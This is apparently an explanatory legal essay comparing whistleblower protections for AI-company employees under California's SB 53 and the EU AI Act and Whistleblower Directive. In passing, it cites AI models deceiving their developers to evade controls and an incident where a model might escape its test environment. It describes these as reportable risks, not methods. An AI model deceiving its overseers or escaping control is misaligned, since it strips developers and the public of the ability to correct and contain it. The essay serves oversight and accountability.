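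The main protection is for a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Those incidents are:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or their theft or alteration, if this causes death, injury or property damage;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
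- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that increases catastrophic risk.

The Institute for Law & AI thinks that most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered. A broad reading would also cover anyone in information security, because they help prevent the theft of model weights. A narrow reading would cover only staff who deal with catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide between them, and until then employees in borderline roles can't be sure whether they are covered.

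A covered employee may report that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

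The law lets covered employees report a danger even if it has not yet caused harm. San Francisco Public Press reported that the law mostly protects people only after harm has occurred, but this seems to be a misreading. Most of the critical safety incidents the law lists do require harm, but the list determines which employees are protected, not what they may report. Wiener was therefore right when he told the newspaper that he thought the law applied "before or after" the harm. The wording is also simpler in this respect than that of Grassley's bill, which requires a failure to respond to the danger.

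But the danger has to be very large. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would not be enough, nor would hundreds of deaths in separate incidents. A cyberattack that a person directs with a model's help does not count, however large it is. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that had supported an early draft, said a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball". Her criticism is somewhat unfair, since the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, but it is still hard to estimate the casualties from something that has never happened.

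The Hugging Face incident shows how hard it can be to qualify for this protection. An employee who warned that OpenAI's model might break out of its test environment would be describing a model that evades control. But she would also need to be a covered employee and have reason to think the escape could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A break-in at another company's systems might well fall short of that threshold.

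SB 53 does more for employees who report breaches of its own transparency rules. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents and avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Breaking these rules is now illegal, so section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a violation, including those outside safety teams. The Institute for Law & AI regards this as the law's major success. This protection would cover a case like Kokotajlo's if the company had broken its published framework, and it might have covered Saunders's concern about the theft of GPT-4 if OpenAI was not following the security practices it had promised.

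SB 1047 would have protected more workers than SB 53 does, and for reporting more kinds of danger. It would have protected a contract red-teamer who reported that a model could help build a biological weapon. SB 53 does not protect her unless a court decides that she is really an employee. It protects a product engineer who finds the same thing only if her duties include safety risks or the company has broken a law. SB 1047 also set its damage threshold at half of SB 53's and covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in which a model gave a person precise instructions.

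### Where to report, and what happens after retaliation

Under SB 53, covered employees may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The law is clearer than SB 1047 on internal reports because it expressly forbids retaliation for them. It does not define "federal authority," and the Institute for Law & AI warns that the term may not include members of Congress. The law does not protect disclosures to journalists or the public.

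Employees can also use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline, whose staff must keep a caller's identity confidential during the initial review. Employees' reports are exempt from public records requests. The Attorney General may pass a report to the legislature, the governor or other agencies but, as the Institute for Law & AI points out, has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has broken no law.

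A frontier developer may not use a contract or policy to prevent a covered employee from making these reports. Section 1102.5 mentions only rules, regulations and policies, so adding contracts closes a gap. The new ban also has no trade-secret exception. Under SB 53, agreements like OpenAI's old exit agreements could not lawfully stop a covered employee from going to the Attorney General, but a company could still ask her not to criticise it in public. Unlike Grassley's bill, SB 53 does not say whether former employees count as covered employees, which matters for exit agreements.

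Large frontier developers must also offer covered employees an anonymous internal channel, with the same updates to the reporter and directors as in SB 1047. But the law does not stop a company from trying to work out who made a report, which may be easy if only a small safety team can use the channel. A covered employee needs only good faith to use the channel but reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation, so she could use it properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and punished her.

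SB 53 applies the contributing-factor test in court and places the same heavy burden of proof on the company as the aviation law does. Grassley's bill does not clearly extend this test to court cases.

A worker can also ask for an injunction, a court order that could protect her job while the case continues. The judge must issue appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees into silence. An appeal does not suspend the order. Since a lawsuit can take years, an injunction may be the most useful remedy in the new sections.

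The financial remedies are weaker. The new sections let a court award legal fees, and they preserve remedies under other laws, but they do not provide for back pay or damages, or set a filing deadline. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises these omissions. The $1 million maximum penalty applies to breaches of the transparency rules, not to retaliation. The Institute for Law & AI points instead to the Labor Code's $10,000 penalty for retaliation, which would hardly deter a company with $500 million in revenue. Even that penalty might not cover retaliation for reporting a lawful danger, because section 1102.5 imposes it only for violations of that section.

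### The dispute over SB 53's narrowness

Older laws for aviation, railways, motor vehicles and health care already protected reports about safety practices that might not be illegal, and several also protect contractors, according to San Francisco Public Press. Wiener called his law "a very bold new step" and said it was the first he knew of to protect such reports. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers and had backed an early draft, found the narrowing "concerning" in an industry with so little regulation.

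Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI defended the limit on who was protected as a compromise. He said that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly against companies, and that developers had a legitimate interest in their trade secrets. The limit may also lead to better-informed reports, because the people it covers work on safety.

SB 53 protects only reports made to officials or within the company, not leaks to the press, and the Attorney General must strongly consider trade secrets before passing a report on. Both limits weaken the trade-secret argument. The argument about expertise does not justify leaving out contractors whom a company hires specifically to test for catastrophic risks. Keeping SB 1047's rule for contractors and advisers, which covered only those who worked on such risks, would have been a better compromise.

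In November 2025 Wiener said he had no plans to update SB 53. From 1 January 2027 the Attorney General must publish an annual report with anonymised information about the disclosures from covered employees that the office has reviewed. The law does not require these reports to count disclosures by other staff, or those that employees make only to their company or to a federal authority.

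## The EU AI Office's reporting channel and the Whistleblower Directive

Employees of AI companies in the European Union rely on two separate arrangements. One is a channel for sending reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose AI models. These are models that can do many different tasks, such as the model behind a chatbot. The other is the Whistleblower Directive of 2019, which requires every member state to ban retaliation. The channel opened in November 2025, but the Directive did not fully cover reports about the AI Act until August 2026, so for eight months people could report a breach without being sure that the law would protect them.

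### The AI Office's whistleblower tool

The AI Office opened its AI Act Whistleblower Tool on 24 November 2025, MLex reported in *New tool for whistleblowing on EU's AI law has launched, Commission says* (2025). The tool gave insiders something close to the clear point of contact that Saunders had requested from U.S. senators a year earlier.

The European Commission says the tool is for people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or to a provider of AI systems (products built on models, such as chatbot apps) that the Office supervises. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among these people. Former employees can also use the tool.

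Whistleblowers can write in any official EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous. Each gets a secure inbox, where the Office can ask further questions and the whistleblower can answer without giving a name. This is an advantage over an anonymous letter, whose author investigators can't reach. The Office has promised to confirm receipt within seven working days and to say within 14 whether the case falls within its powers. It should give feedback on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

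*EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), adds that three staff members receive all the reports and need the whistleblower's consent before they share identifying information with third parties. AIWI supports insiders at AI companies and had advised the Office on the channel's policies. It liked the result but said it could not verify the protections in practice. Encryption also does little to hide a whistleblower's identity if only a few people at the company knew the facts in the report.

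The Commission's case for the tool is that insiders "may be among the first to notice potential breaches of the law", according to its guidance, quoted in Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). Saunders and Kokotajlo had made nearly the same point to Newsom. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues". In these, the Office learns about a company largely from the company itself, so reports from employees are useful because they can include what the company left out.

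It is hard to judge how much insiders trust the tool, because neither the European Commission's page about it nor its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives the number of reports so far.

A separate complaint tool is open to any person or organisation. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* explains that complainants must identify themselves and can complain only about AI systems under the Office's supervision. They cannot use it for breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which contain the duties of providers of general-purpose models. A third channel accepts complaints about those duties, but only from companies that build their own systems on another provider's model. An independent researcher who suspects that a company skipped safety tests on its newest model therefore can't use any of the three channels, while an employee of that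 company can use the whistleblower tool.

People outside the EU can also use the channel, which matters because many of the leading AI companies are American. AIWI says that a Californian employee could report to the AI Office but would get no EU protection against retaliation. SB 53 would not clearly protect her either, because it does not name the AI Office as a recipient of reports. If her concern qualifies under SB 53, she would be safer taking it to the Attorney General first. AIWI suggests that some Americans could get protection through the SEC if their information shows that a company misled its shareholders, but they would have to follow a separate procedure.

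### What the Directive protects

Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache negotiated the AI Act for the European Parliament. Article 87, a single sentence, applies the Whistleblower Directive to "the reporting of infringements" of the Act and to the protection of the people who report them (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 87*). The Act's preamble gives little reasoning for this, only that whistleblowers "should be protected under the Union law".

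*Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) sets minimum standards that each member state must write into its own law. It covers employees, the self-employed, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees, job applicants and former staff, as well as people who work for contractors and suppliers. It also protects colleagues and relatives who could face retaliation for someone else's report. The directive would cover a contract red-teamer, whom SB 53 leaves out.

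To be protected, whistleblowers need "reasonable grounds to believe" that their information was true when they reported it and that it fell within the Directive's scope. They keep that protection even if they were wrong on both points, though anyone who knowingly reports false information faces penalties. They can also report attempts to hide a breach, and breaches that have not happened yet but are very likely to.

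A whistleblower may report inside the company or go straight to a public authority. Companies with 50 or more workers must run an internal reporting channel, and member states must encourage people to use it first where the company can deal with the problem and the whistleblower sees no risk of retaliation. The Council of the European Union, which represents national governments, defended this part of the 2019 compromise by arguing that internal reports help resolve risks early and spare companies unjustified damage to their reputation. People who report to an EU body, such as the AI Office, qualify for protection on the same terms as those who report to a national authority.

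The Directive also protects some people who go public, which neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill does. One of these conditions has to hold:

- The person reported to an authority, with or without trying the company first, and nobody took appropriate action in time. The limit is normally three months.
- The person reasonably believes that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because it risks irreversible damage.
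- The person reasonably believes that a report to the authority would lead to retaliation or would probably achieve nothing, for example because someone may destroy the evidence.

This comes close to the last and most contentious demand in the "Right to Warn" letter. The big difference is that the Directive requires a breach of EU law. An employee who feared a catastrophe several years away might also struggle to call it imminent, although the Directive's wording on irreversible damage would help her. Koivula and Koch, who wrote a guide to the Directive for AI insiders, warn that member states have implemented this part in different ways and often treat going public as a last resort.

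In court, the worker has to show that she made a report and then suffered a detriment. The court must then presume that the detriment was retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it acted on "duly justified grounds". This is easier for the worker than the American contributing-factor test, because she does not have to link the report to the detriment. Unlike the American test, the Directive does not specify how strong the employer's proof must be, so employers might have an easier time in some European courts.

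The Directive limits contracts like OpenAI's old exit agreements. People who report a breach under its rules do not violate any restriction on disclosure if they reasonably believed they had to disclose the information to reveal the breach. No agreement can waive these rights, and an employer can't require a worker in advance to arbitrate disputes over them. Banned retaliation includes blacklisting and "financial loss", so cancelling a whistleblower's vested equity would almost certainly count, and shutting her out of tender offers probably would too. Member states must also provide full compensation, which SB 53's new sections do not. A company could still enforce a non-disparagement agreement over matters that involve no breach.

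### The wait until August 2026

When the tool opened, the Commission warned in its guidance that there was "no legal protection against retaliation by your employer" for people who broke an NDA to report a possible AI Act breach. Until 2 August 2026, they had to rely mainly on the Office to keep their identity secret.

Law Society Gazette's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025) quotes the Commission as saying that the Directive might already cover some AI-related activities through its rules on product safety, consumer protection, privacy and information security. AIWI went further and argued that the AI Act was itself a product safety law, so the Directive covered it from the start. That reading was plausible, but the Commission did not share it, and an employee would have been unwise to risk a job by relying on it.

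Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world's first whistleblower mailbox for AI* welcomed the tool and said that SB 53 did not meet the same standard. This was only partly true for the first seven months of 2026. The EU had the better channel, but a safety researcher in San Francisco had legal protection against retaliation for reporting a catastrophic risk, while a colleague in Paris who reported a breach of the AI Act might have had none.

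Protection began on 2 August 2026 as planned. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) had amended the AI Act only weeks earlier, but it left Article 87 unchanged and confirmed 2 August as the Act's general starting date. The AI Office's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect the same day. The Office can now demand documents and access to models, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

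The amendments did change what people can report. They postponed the main duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. Until then, an employee who finds that such a system does not meet those duties usually has no breach to report. But the amendments also extended the Office's supervision to systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, so more people can use its reporting tool. They also banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, and insiders have been able to report breaches of that ban since 2 December 2026.

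### Gaps in national law

The AI Office cannot reinstate workers, so anyone who suffers retaliation has to use the law of a member state, and these laws vary. Koivula and Koch found that by July 2025 every member state had adopted a law to carry out the Directive. But a 2024 Commission report had criticised several of these laws over which breaches they covered and how well they protected people from retaliation. Member states had also not yet added the AI Act to these laws. Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, had not named a body to receive reports about AI.

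Some of these gaps may have closed since. Any that remain could cause real trouble, because a worker generally can't enforce an EU directive directly against a private employer. The EU applied the Directive to AI through a cross-reference in Article 87 of the AI Act, without adding the Act to the Directive's own list of laws. If a country copied that list into its national law and never updated it, an employer could argue that the national law doesn't cover reports about the AI Act.

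The worker would have a good answer, because Article 87 is part of a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, and national courts must interpret their own law in line with EU law as far as they can. She should probably win, but the case might be long. Koivula and Koch, writing before the tool existed, expected the strongest protection to come from reporting to a national authority, which could then pass the case to Brussels. The Directive treats the two routes equally, but their advice still makes sense in a country whose law is out of date. However, not every national authority accepts anonymous reports.

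### Dangers that break no rule

The Directive covers only breaches of EU law, so the protection of an employee at an AI company depends on what the AI Act requires of the company. The Directive has no equivalent of the "substantial and specific danger" standard in Grassley's bill.

Under the AI Act, providers of the most capable models, those that may pose "systemic" risks (risks of large-scale harm), must evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The European Commission includes chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among these risks. An employee who fears that a model could help someone make a biological weapon can therefore often report the danger as a breach, on the grounds that the company has not properly assessed or reduced it. She doesn't have to estimate casualties or damage,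 as she would under SB 53.

Saunders's concern that engineers could have stolen GPT-4 would easily fall under the Directive today. Koivula and Koch give almost the same example of a report that the Directive protects, one about weak cybersecurity around a model with systemic risk.

The Hugging Face incident is a harder case. Loss of control is one of the listed risks, so an employee could have reported that OpenAI was not doing enough to keep its model from escaping its test environment. But the AI Act mainly regulates models that companies place on the EU market, and Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether the Directive covers risks that come only from a company's internal use of a model. If the model was still unreleased, the employee might have had no breach to report. This is a serious weakness, because a company knows least about a model's dangers before release.

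Other dangers also fall wholly or largely outside the Act's duties. Providers of less capable models mostly have to document them, adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training data, so the provider of a dangerous but specialised model might break no rule. Providers of models released before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. An employee may also believe that her company has taken every required step but still accepted far too much risk. The Directive treats conduct that defeats "the object or the purpose" of a rule as a breach, which could help her if the company's risk assessment was a mere formality. That provision would not help someone like Kokotajlo, who worried about how OpenAI would behave in the future.

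The whistleblower tool makes this limit easy to miss. According to AIWI, the Office also welcomes information on "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". If an engineer reports a danger that breaks no law, the Office will keep her identity confidential, but she may have no protection if her employer identifies her. Her best argument would be that she reasonably believed the danger was a breach, partly because the Office had invited such reports.
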